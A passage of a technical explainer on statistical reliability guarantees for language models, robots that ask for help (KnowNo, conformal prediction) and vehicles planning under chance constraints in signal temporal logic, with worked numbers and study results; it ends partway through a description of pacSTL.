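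Suppose a model fails on 3 of 10 test questions for a single kind of task. A prior belief about the failure rate acts like extra, imaginary test results. If the assessors accept any prior worth one to three extra failures and one to three extra successes, the estimated failure rate lies between 4/14 = 29% and 6/14 = 43%. With 300 failures in 1,000 questions, the range shrinks to between 30.0% and 30.2%, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

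Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. One reading benchmark has yes/no questions about short passages and the other has multiple-choice questions from high-school exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on the first and 55.2% on the second, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. These scores imply the following failure rates for three profiles:

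| Share of exam questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

The two models are nearly equal for the first user and very different for the third. GPT-4o's score of 55.2% on the exam questions looks doubtful, because GPT-4o-mini, the smaller version of the same model, scored 82%. The paper also ranks GPT-4o second of the four models overall, whereas its published scores would put it last, at about 68% against roughly 80% for the others. The user profiles are invented, since no usage records were available. The table is therefore better evidence that the profile can matter than of how much it matters for GPT-4o's users.

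The range of priors does not cover all the uncertainty. In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6%, 1,900 test results and the correct profile, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. They missed the true rate because of ordinary sampling error, but the method's wider 90% interval, from 54.5% to 61.0%, contained it. A much simpler calculation that treated each kind of task separately gave 57.8%, so HIP-LLM's added complexity did not make the estimate noticeably more accurate.

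### Teams of agents and an uncertain profile

HIP-LLM's main results treat the profile as known. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) puts a range on it. If m of M recorded requests are of some kind, that kind's share is placed between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight of the prior, counted in imaginary requests. With s = 2 and two hard requests out of ten, the hard share lies between 17% and 33%, and the model in the earlier example would have a failure rate between 0.9% and 1.7%. With 200 hard requests out of 1,000, both ends of the failure-rate range are close to 1.1%. The range for the hard share leaves out sampling error, which is large for small logs. Two hard requests out of ten are compatible with a true share from about 3% to 56%.

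Tunctürk and colleagues applied their method to a team of three models that read a web page about a chemical and list its official hazard codes. The team keeps each code that a majority of the models report. Each model read the pages for nine substances ten times. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs on substances with several codes, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. No model failed on the two substances with a single code. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed a profile in which 20% of substances have a single code.

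| System | Range for the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05%–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2%–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9%–37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | 3.6%–6.2% |
| Majority vote, from the observed votes | 1.2%–5.0% |

The vote was much safer than the two weaker models but not clearly safer than the best one. The calculation also includes the chance v that the voting program fails. If the models outvote the correct answer with probability w, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)w, so it is never more reliable than the voting program. At v = 5% the range rises to 8.3%–10.8%, which removes most of the advantage over Gemini.

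Allowing the share of single-code substances to vary from 5% to 35% widened the range for the vote from 3.6%–6.2% to 2.9%–6.7%. Uncertainty about the profile mattered less here than uncertainty about the models. But ten readings of one page are not independent, and when Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the ranges became 4.8%–40.7% for the vote and 0.4%–33.5% for GPT-5-mini, too wide to tell the two apart.

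### Limits for each kind of request

A developer can avoid guessing the profile by publishing a limit on the failure rate for each kind of request, such as "at most 0.1% on easy requests and 5% on hard ones". Each user can then work out a limit for their own mix of requests, which is never above 5%. This promise is stronger than an average and takes more trials to check. Under the zero-failure rule, checking a limit of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 trials, so checking it for twenty kinds of request would take about 6,000.

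The kinds must also be recognisable before anyone knows the answer. The chemical study sorted requests by the number of codes in the official record, so a working system couldn't sort new requests the same way. Wording, language and document format may need their own categories, because the limit for each kind applies to an average over the different ways people make the request.

### Users who search for failures

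An operational profile describes people who send requests for their own purposes. Someone trying to extract dangerous instructions chooses each request based on the previous answer, so the requests don't come from any fixed distribution. Zhao accepts this as a limit of the approach. The set of possible distributions described in the previous section now includes every distribution. If even one request reliably produces a failure, the worst-case failure rate is 100%. Limits for each kind of request don't help, because the attacker can pick the worst request within a kind.

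Even an unskilled search can find failures that are rare, given enough attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, 5,000 attempts are almost certain to cause at least one. Skilled searches do better. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search that exposed a high share of errors on all five datasets it started from. That share depends on how good the search is, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter an error.

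Zhao replies by making two separate claims. The claim about ordinary users relies on sampling from their profile, and the claim about attackers relies on adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning. This division is reasonable for a wrong answer about a bill, which mostly harms the person who asked. It is less reassuring for instructions that help someone build a weapon, because a few determined users could account for most of the harm. For such instructions, the requirement should define exposure as the attacker's effort, such as the number of hours experts search without success. Providers can also limit how many attempts each account gets.

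### What counts as a failure

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a language model has no specification to violate. Code can be tested, but the measured success rate still depends on which attempts count. On 257 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 47.1% when only its first attempt counted and on 49.4% when any of three could count. The rate also depends on whether refusals count as failures. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), which Zhao cites, reports that models trained to follow instructions were correct more often than models without that training, but also gave more plausible wrong answers and avoided fewer questions. They would therefore compare better under a rule that counts refusals as failures than under one that counts only wrong answers.

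People disagree about individual answers in open-ended text. When two people rated 100 answers for Zhou and colleagues, their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model scored the rest, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with the human ratings.

One response is to set limits only on serious failures, which people should find easier to agree on. Zhao's example is a customer-support model that handles billing disputes. Serious failures include giving materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account information and falsely reporting that the dispute is settled. The operator accepts the model only if the upper 95% confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. In the invented result, the estimate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the model doesn't pass. Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would give these figures.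 At the same observed rate, the model would need roughly 1,400 conversations to pass.

When failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose an automated judge misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. The two users in the first example have true failure rates of 0.345% and 2.55%, but their measured rates would be about 2.3% and 4.0%. More test conversations would not correct this. Zhao recommends having experts audit a sample of the judge's decisions and including the judge's error in the final bound. But measuring a 2% false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 19,000 audited good answers, and an error of 0.2 points is still large next to a failure rate of 0.345%. Having people check every flagged answer takes less work, about 230 answers in every 10,000 for the first user. That removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed failures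 to estimate.

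## A robot that asks for help: failure probability and confidence

A language model that hands doubtful cases to a person may fail much less often than one that always answers. KnowNo, a method from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, applies this idea to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model proposes the robot's next action, and the robot asks a person to choose when several actions remain plausible. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which bowl the person means.

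In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the user sets a success rate, and the method calculates how uncertain a case must be before the robot asks for help. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into sets of answers. Each set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, even if the scores are poor.

### From scores to questions

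The probability a language model assigns to a sentence tends to fall as the sentence gets longer, so a long correct plan can score below a short wrong one. KnowNo avoids this by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. The model writes four different next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probabilities of the five letters serve as scores. These scores can be compared with one another, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the option is right 90% of the time.

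The conformal procedure corrects for this in five steps, where ε is the permitted failure rate:

1. Collect N example scenes with instructions, called the calibration set, and have a person mark the correct option in each.
2. Give each scene the score 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
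4. In a new scene, keep every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option is left, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

Suppose there are 19 calibration scenes and ε is 10%. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th-lowest score, or the second-highest. If q is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the robot keeps both and asks for help. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, the robot acts because no other option can reach 0.15.

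The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new scene comes from the same distribution as the 19 calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. With probability 18/20 it is among the lowest 18, in which case it is no higher than q and the robot keeps the correct option. This holds regardless of the language model's quality, but a worse model produces a higher q, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often.

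If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses a wrong action only when the correct option is missing from the set, so its success rate is at least 1 − ε. In a task with several steps, each action changes the next scene, so the steps are not independent. To make the guarantee cover the whole task, Ren and colleagues score the task by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action at any step.

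### How often the robot asked

Ren and colleagues calibrated with 400 scenes. Labeling them took a person about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the place. With a target of 85% and 200 trials of each kind, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than the other methods.

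The closest competitor in design, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their total exceeds a threshold. It has no guarantee, because the model's probabilities may be wrong. At some success rates, KnowNo needed as much as 24% less human help. For the tests on real robots, Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans:

| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a question |
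|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen errands (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo lowered the question rate by 14 percentage points in both tasks, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of its errands, short of the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and that its arm can carry out the plan.

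The sorting test is also too small to check the guarantee closely. KnowNo succeeded in 37 of 50 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 85%. The evidence for the promised rate therefore comes mainly from the mathematical argument and the simulations.

Changing the language model affected the number of questions much more than the success rate. GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E regardless of which options they labelled, but 87% of its kitchen plans were correct because the robot asked for help 86% of the time. A better planner would ask less often at the same guaranteed success rate.

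*CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model further with the conformal step in mind, so the robot asks substantially fewer questions under the same kind of guarantee. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) points out that KnowNo guarantees a success rate but doesn't minimise cost, and instead weighs the stated cost of a question against the robot's measured accuracy. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), other work separates ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. This matters because a person can easily say which bowl they meant but may be no better than the model at a hard planning problem.

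### One robot has one calibration set

The rank argument averages over random draws of both the calibration set and the new scene. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call this a marginal guarantee in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. It would describe a robot that received a fresh calibration set before every task. A real robot has one set, so its failure rate may be higher or lower than the average over all possible sets.

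Coverage is the probability that the kept options include the correct one. It is fixed for a given calibration set but varies between sets, following a known bell-like curve called a Beta distribution. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, use the example of 100 calibration points and a 90% target, which gives a Beta(91, 10) distribution with a mean of 0.901 and a standard deviation of 0.03. About 45% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 5.5% give coverage below 85%.

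Suppose 1,000 households each calibrate a robot with 100 scenes of their own. Across the fleet, the robots keep the correct option about 90% of the time, as guaranteed. But about 55 households have a robot with less than 85% coverage, and about ten have one below 82%. The marginal guarantee may be enough for the manufacturer, who cares about the fleet, but a household needs a guarantee about its own robot.

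A calibration-conditional guarantee combines a coverage level with a confidence level, such as at least 90% coverage for the robot with 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration set. To get this guarantee from 100 scenes, the engineer sets the threshold at the 97th lowest score instead of the 91st. This threshold is too low only if at most three of the 100 scores exceed the true 90th percentile, which happens with probability 0.8%.

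With the threshold at the 97th score, average coverage is 96%, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often than a 90% target would require. This extra margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 400 scenes, an average of about 93% is enough for 90% coverage at 99% confidence, and with 1,000 scenes, about 92% is enough.

Ren and colleagues used this stronger guarantee, with 99% confidence. For a target of 85% and 400 scenes, the exact calculation sets the threshold at the 357th score, while the marginal guarantee would use the 341st. Using the 357th score gives an average coverage of 89%.

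Some versions of the calculation are easier but more conservative. One that Lindemann and colleagues describe raises the target by √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), where N is the number of scenes and 1 − δ is the confidence. With 100 scenes and 99% confidence, this raises a 90% target to 105%, which is impossible, so the robot would have to ask every time.

A marginal guarantee of 99% needs at least 99 scenes. Guaranteeing 99% coverage with 99% confidence needs at least 459, the same number as the zero-failure rule. KnowNo has 400 scenes, so it could meet the second guarantee only by keeping every option and always asking for help.

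### Other two-level guarantees

Conformal prediction adjusts a system until it meets a target. To measure how often a finished system fails, it is simpler to count failures in fresh trials. The Clopper–Pearson method, from 1934, then sets an upper limit at the highest failure rate for which the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer is at least δ. For example, three failures in 500 trials give a measured rate of 0.6% and an upper limit of about 1.5% at 95% confidence. With no failures, the method reduces to the zero-failure rule.

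The scenario approach covers a design that engineers fit to the sampled conditions, such as the smallest safety zone that contains every recorded path of a robot. The design must satisfy all N samples, and the problem must be convex, roughly meaning that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. If the design has d adjustable quantities, its violation probability is at most p with confidence 1 − δ when

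the sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ δ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. With one adjustable quantity, this is again the zero-failure rule. With five, a limit of 1% at 95% confidence takes about 910 samples instead of 299. The engineer may discard a few awkward samples to get a better design, at the price of more data.

Machine learning researchers call all such statements "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds, where "approximately" refers to the failure probability and "probably" to the confidence. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) derives the calibration-conditional conformal guarantee from scenario theory, so these methods are closely related.

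Counting failures and conformal prediction still give different results in practice. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, estimated where a simulated chaotic oscillator could move and then bounded the error of the estimate. With 1,500 test runs, the average limit on the error was 2.26% from counting failures and 2.80% from conformal prediction. With 15,000 runs, the limits were 0.73% and 0.84%. The conformal limit was higher because its guarantee requires the engineer to fix the error rate before seeing the data, so to use the observed number of failures, Dietrich and colleagues had to allow for every number that might have occurred.

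*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) identifies three published papers that misuse the conformal guarantee to certify the safety of control systems. In its example, an engineer calibrates on two runs, each either safe or a crash. The method predicts "safe" unless both runs crash, in which case it predicts "safe or crash". The theorem guarantees, with at least 81% confidence, that the prediction is right at least 10% of the time.

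Suppose the system crashes in 95% of runs. There is then about a 90% chance that both calibration runs crash, in which case the method makes the prediction that cannot be wrong. Otherwise it predicts "safe", which is wrong 95% of the time. The guarantee holds only because the method usually makes an empty prediction, so an engineer learns little from it about how often the system crashes. Coppola and Mazo recommend Clopper–Pearson and similar intervals for estimating the crash rate, which seems right, since these are also simpler and gave tighter limits in the oscillator test.

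### The price of each level

The zero-failure rule requires roughly ln(1/δ)/p trials, so confidence is cheap and a low failure probability is expensive:

| Limit on failure probability | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give similar tables for industrial software in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Showing that software fails at most 10^−8 times per hour requires 300 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 460 million at 99%.

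Engineers sometimes add the failure limit p to δ, the chance that the limit doesn't hold. If the failure rate is at most p with confidence 1 − δ, then the probability of failure on the next run, averaged over both the data and the run, is at most p + δ. For KnowNo, with p = 15% and δ = 1%, the sum is 16%. This limit is safe but loose, because the actual average for 400 scenes is 11%.

Raising confidence takes few extra trials, so most of the total should go to p. A tester who wants to keep the sum at 1% could choose p = δ = 0.5%, which takes 1,058 failure-free trials, but p = 0.9% and δ = 0.1% takes only 765. A limit of 1% with 95% confidence has a sum of 6%, most of it from the 5% chance of a misleading test.

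The sum does not show how failures are grouped. A total of 2% could mean that every robot fails on 2% of its runs, or that there is a 2% chance of a bad calibration that makes every run fail. A single run is equally likely to fail in both cases. If a manufacturer copies one threshold to 10,000 robots, the second case is a 2% chance that the whole fleet is defective, which matters much more to an insurer or a regulator than the first case.

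A bound on the average failure rate gives only a weak high-confidence bound. An average of at most 1% across calibration sets guarantees only that the rate is at most 20% with 95% confidence, because one calibration set in twenty could give a 20% failure rate while the others give none.

### Starting from a belief

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that this particular system meets its limit, which a confidence level does not. But the calculation needs a prior belief, and assessors can rarely justify a complete one.

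Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements from the assessor and then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies it to a driverless-car monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Before seeing any operating data, the assessor is 90% sure that the monitor's error rate is no more than 1.09 × 10^−10 per decision. The aim is to be 95% sure that the rate is below some limit b.

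In the least favourable case, the monitor has either exactly the target rate t = 1.09 × 10^−10, with probability 0.9, or a rate just above b. The assessor's odds must rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.11. After n decisions without an error, the odds rise by a factor of about e^(n(b − t)), so

n ≈ ln 2.11/(b − t) = 0.75/(b − t).

For b = 10^−9, this is about 840 million decisions, compared with 3 billion under the zero-failure rule. The saving comes from the prior belief. An assessor who began only 50% sure would need about 2.94/(b − t) decisions, which is no saving. When the claim is close to the target, the method can require more decisions than the zero-failure rule. For b = 1.2 × 10^−10, it requires 68 billion instead of 25 billion.

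If the monitor makes one mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor can no longer be 95% sure. If the log shows only that an error occurred, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to regain that confidence. If the log also shows whether the monitor intervened needlessly or missed a danger, the assessor needs about 10 trillion.

The more detailed log leads to the more cautious answer because a good monitor might almost never make that kind of mistake, in which case seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes that mistake, no further record can restore confidence. Analysts who use a coarse log with a "conservative" method can therefore reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

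Salako and Muhammad also test the assumption that decisions are independent. If the assessor gives some weight to a model in which each outcome depends on the previous one, a growing error-free record first raises confidence and then lowers it towards zero, because a very long run of successes could simply mean that conditions stayed easy.

The assessor was already 90% sure before the first decision, so the 95% depends mostly on the evidence for the prior.

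### Common misreadings

- "The robot is right 85% of the time when it acts alone." The guarantee covers all scenes, including those in which a person helped. In the kitchen test, the robot acted alone in 33% of scenes, and 13% of all its plans were wrong. If every wrong plan came from those scenes, the robot was wrong in 39% of them.
- "At most 5% of accepted answers are wrong." Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, limit the probability that a system accepts a translation from ordinary language into temporal logic and that the translation is wrong. Suppose that the translator errs 30% of the time and the limit is 5%. A useless filter could meet the limit by accepting 17% of translations at random, and 30% of the accepted ones would still be wrong.
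- "Similar conditions are good enough." Ladkin and Littlewood insist on an identical distribution of inputs. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records contain no such input, so the software looks reliable, but it fails whenever a new customer's equipment happens to produce that combination.
- "The developers know what the software depends on." In another of their cases, the developers assured assessors that a program didn't use satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

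## A vehicle and an obstacle: chance constraints in signal temporal logic

KnowNo's robot can stop and ask a person when it is unsure. A moving vehicle rarely has time to ask, so it allows for uncertainty by keeping further from obstacles. Suppose a vehicle must always stay at least 1 metre from a parked van, and its sensors locate the van with some error. In signal temporal logic (STL), which states timed requirements on measured signals, the rule is G(distance ≥ 1). If the error has no upper limit, no path satisfies this rule for certain. The vehicle can instead satisfy a chance constraint, such as a probability of at least 99% that the distance is at least 1 metre.

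### From a probability to a safety margin

Take a single moment, and let m be the estimated distance to the nearest side of the van. Suppose the error follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.5 metres. The true distance is then m + σZ, where Z is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The vehicle is too close when Z is below (1 − m)/σ. Since 1% of the values of Z lie below −2.326, the chance constraint holds exactly when

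m ≥ 1 + 2.326σ = 1 + 1.16 = 2.16 metres.

The planner can now ignore the probability and keep the estimated distance at 2.16 metres or more.

The same conversion works for a boundary that the vehicle has learned from data. Sadigh and Kapoor, in *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2016), write such a condition as a·x < 0, where x is the vehicle's position and the weights a are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The sum a·x is then Gaussian too, with mean μ·x and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx). It is negative with a probability above 99% when

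μ·x + 2.326 √(xᵀΣx) < 0.

The square root depends on x, so the margin is wider in places where the vehicle knows less about the boundary.

Uncertainty about the vehicle's own future position also widens the margin. If every second of driving adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the total standard deviation is 0.5 metres after 25 seconds and 1 metre after 100. *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) limits this growth with a controller that keeps correcting deviations. Its planner enlarges obstacles and shrinks goal regions as the uncertainty rises.

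### One moment or the whole journey

The probability can go in two places in an STL formula. It can apply to the basic condition,

G(P(distance ≥ 1) ≥ 0.99),

so that at every moment the vehicle has at least a 99% chance of being clear at that moment. Or it can apply to the whole formula,

P(G(distance ≥ 1)) ≥ 0.99,

so that the vehicle has at least a 99% chance of staying clear for the entire journey.

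Suppose the journey has 100 steps, the errors at different steps are independent, and the vehicle is clear of the van with probability exactly 99% at each step. The vehicle obeys the per-moment rule, but its chance of staying clear throughout is only 0.99^100 ≈ 37%. That chance depends on how long errors last. If the vehicle drives parallel to the van and never updates its estimate of the van's position, it is either clear at every step or too close at every step, so its chance of staying clear throughout is 99%.

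For "eventually", the per-moment version is stricter. A robot that will pass through a doorway at one of ten steps, each equally likely, is certain to pass through it eventually. But its chance of being there is never more than 10% at any step, so it fails the requirement F(P(in doorway) ≥ 0.9).

"Or" behaves the same way. If another car has a 50% chance of having already passed and a 50% chance of having stopped well short, the road is certainly clear. But neither event has a probability of 80%, so a rule that requires at least 80% for one of them is not satisfied.

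Sadigh and Kapoor's probabilistic STL attaches a probability to each basic condition. In *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*, Jha, Raman and colleagues introduce a logic that does the same but also allows "and" and "or" inside the probability. They argue that the timing of a mission is usually certain, while the uncertainty in perception concerns one instant at a time. This describes the source of the uncertainty well, but passengers bear the risk of the whole journey. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes related logics that state requirements directly on the distribution of the robot's position.

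Lindemann and colleagues apply the limit to the whole formula when they assess a finished controller. Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues (2017) apply it to the whole formula when they design a controller, in *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*. Their controller plans to the end of the task, takes one step, observes the result and plans again. Allowing a 1% chance of failure at every replanning could add up to far more than 1% over the whole task, so they divide the permitted failure probability by the number of steps. They then replace the limit on the formula with conservative linear conditions that a program can solve quickly. In a simulated heating and ventilation system, this controller could use significantly less energy than one that plans for the worst case.

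### Dividing the permitted risk

The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, is the usual way to turn a limit on the journey into limits on its steps. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the vehicle has at most a 0.01% chance of being too close at each of 100 steps, its chance of being too close at any point is at most 1%, however the errors are related. The stricter limit at each step raises the margin from 1.16 to 1.86 metres.

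With independent errors, this is only slightly conservative, because the true probability for the journey is 0.995% and the requirement allows 1%. Jha and colleagues say that the sum is exact for independent events, but it is exact only for events that cannot happen together. If one error persists for the whole journey, the true probability could be as low as 0.01%.

The margin also depends on how finely the planner divides time. With 1,000 steps instead of 100, each step is allowed a risk of 0.001% and the margin grows to 2.13 metres, although the road and the sensors are the same. Errors at neighbouring steps become more alike as the steps get shorter, so the bound loosens.

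Dividing the permitted risk equally among the steps wastes some of it, because a vehicle needs hardly any on an open road. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits Ono and Williams (2008) with the idea of risk allocation, which optimises how to divide the permitted risk. If only 10 of the 100 steps are near the van, each of those 10 can have a risk of almost 0.1%, and the margin next to the van falls to 1.55 metres.

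Jha and colleagues do this iteratively. They first plan a path with equal shares. They then take back half of the unused risk from the steps where the path has room to spare, divide it equally among the steps where the margin restricts the path, and plan again. They repeat this until the improvement falls below 1%. On one map, with a total risk of 1%, four rounds shortened the path by 6% and took 119 seconds. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same inequality and chooses the shares while the system is running.

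### When neither a condition nor its opposite holds

In ordinary STL, a signal satisfies either a condition or its negation. When each must hold with a stated probability, both can fail. If the vehicle has a 50% chance of being clear of the obstacle, then "clear with probability at least 0.9" is false, and so is "not clear with probability at least 0.9".

*Safe Control under Uncertainty* (2015), an earlier version of Sadigh and Kapoor's paper, allowed any level, so a condition and its opposite could both hold. At a level of 0.2, for example, a vehicle with a 50% chance of being clear satisfies both. The published version requires a level of at least 0.5, which prevents both from holding at once, though both can still fail.

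Jha and colleagues therefore define two negations. The logical negation of "clear with probability at least 0.9" is "clear with probability below 0.9", and exactly one of these is true. The probabilistic negation is "not clear with probability at least 0.9", meaning that the probability that the road is not clear is at least 0.9. The choice matters for safety because, when the road has a 50% chance of being clear, a rule that brakes if the probabilistic negation holds does nothing, while a rule that brakes if the logical negation holds stops the vehicle.

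### How a program finds the path

Once each chance constraint is rewritten as a margin, the planner has an ordinary optimisation problem. It chooses the steering and acceleration at each step to minimise a quantity such as fuel use or distance. For limits below 50%, each margin condition is convex, and programs can solve convex problems quickly and reliably. "And" and "always" only add more conditions of the same kind, so the problem remains convex.

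An obstacle in the middle of the road breaks this property. Passing on the left and passing on the right are both acceptable, but the average of the two paths, which would be acceptable in a convex problem, goes through the obstacle. The planner therefore has to choose a side, and it represents the choice with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Jha and colleagues give each side i of the obstacle such a variable zᵢ and write the condition as

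aᵢ·x + bᵢ − M zᵢ ≤ 0,

where M is a very large number. When zᵢ is 1, the condition always holds and has no effect. When zᵢ is 0, the vehicle must be beyond that side, and a further rule makes at least one of the variables 0. "Eventually" and "until" need similar variables to choose a time.

The result is a mixed-integer convex problem. For a box with four sides and a plan of 20 steps, there are 4^20 combinations of sides, about a trillion. Solvers skip most of them by ruling out whole groups that can't beat the best plan found so far, but the worst-case time grows very fast with the number of choices. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) still combines Gaussian margins with yes-or-no variables in this way.

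### The original experiments

Sadigh and Kapoor simulated a small drone that had to fly under a ceiling whose position was unknown. Its sensors labelled points around it as free or blocked, and a classifier turned the labels into a Gaussian belief about the boundary. The drone had to be on the safe side with probability above 95% at every step, and it updated its belief and its plan every 0.03 seconds. The first plan went through the real ceiling because the early belief was wrong. Later measurements corrected the belief, and the drone reached its goal safely. The 95% is therefore based on the classifier's current belief, and it matches the real frequency of success only if that belief is accurate.

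In another simulation, the drone could fly above 0.1 metres only if it was at least 80% sure that its battery had enough charge. It flew up to the goal when the battery reading was exact and stayed low when the reading was very uncertain. In a third simulation, a car turning right at a red light had to keep the chance of coming too close to an approaching car below 20%. The turning car went first when the planner knew the other car's speed exactly, but waited when the speed had a standard deviation of 0.4.

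These experiments show that the plans respond sensibly to uncertainty, but they consist of single example paths with no measured failure rates. A 20% limit is also far too lax for a real road. Each optimisation took less than 2 seconds, which does not show that the method is fast enough for a drone that replans every 0.03 seconds.

Jha and colleagues measured failures by simulating each plan many times with random obstacle positions. In one test, a vehicle crossing a map with uncertain walls took the longer way round an obstacle because the shorter way exceeded the limit on failure probability. With a limit of 1%, it hit something in 8 of 10,000 runs (0.08%). With a limit of 0.1%, it hit nothing in 10,000 runs. Planning took 4.1 seconds, compared with 25.2 for an earlier method. In a second test, a car overtook a trailer that might change lanes. The limit was 1.5%, and the measured failure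 rate was 0.04%.

The plans were thus about 12 and 37 times safer than required, and some of that excess safety requires longer paths or waiting. The first test was difficult for the union bound because each run kept the same wall positions throughout. The simulator also drew those positions from the same Gaussian distributions that the planner assumed. The measured rates therefore show how cautious the method is when its assumptions are correct, but not what happens when they are wrong.

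### If the error is not Gaussian

Safaoui and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and require the limit to hold for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. For a limit η, the multiplier 2.326 becomes √((1 − η)/η), which is 9.95 at 1%. For the van, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the margins are:

| Limit per step | Margin for a Gaussian error | Margin for any distribution |
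|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.16 m | 4.97 m |
| 0.1% | 1.55 m | 15.8 m |
| 0.01% | 1.86 m | 50.0 m |

At 0.01%, which the union bound requires for a 100-step journey, the vehicle would have to stay 51 metres from the van, which is impractical on a road. But the distributions behind these figures aren't absurd. The 4.97-metre figure comes from a sensor that is accurate to 5 centimetres in 99% of cases and wrong by 5 metres in the other 1%. A detector that occasionally mistakes another object for the van could behave this way.

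Sadigh and Kapoor consider the Gaussian assumption mild, because standard methods can approximate many other distributions with a Gaussian. An approximation that is good for typical errors can still be poor for rare ones, and at a limit of 0.01% only the rare ones matter. Engineers would need about 10,000 independent measurements to expect a single error that exceeds the 1.86-metre margin. Risk allocation makes this worse by setting limits so low that the vehicle's safety depends on the part of the distribution with the least data.

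### Learning where the system can go

pacSTL avoids the choice of a distribution. Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *pacSTL*, start from recorded or simulated runs and work in four steps:

1. For each time step, fit a region, such as an ellipsoid, around the states that the system reached in the sampled runs. The sequence of regions forms a tube.
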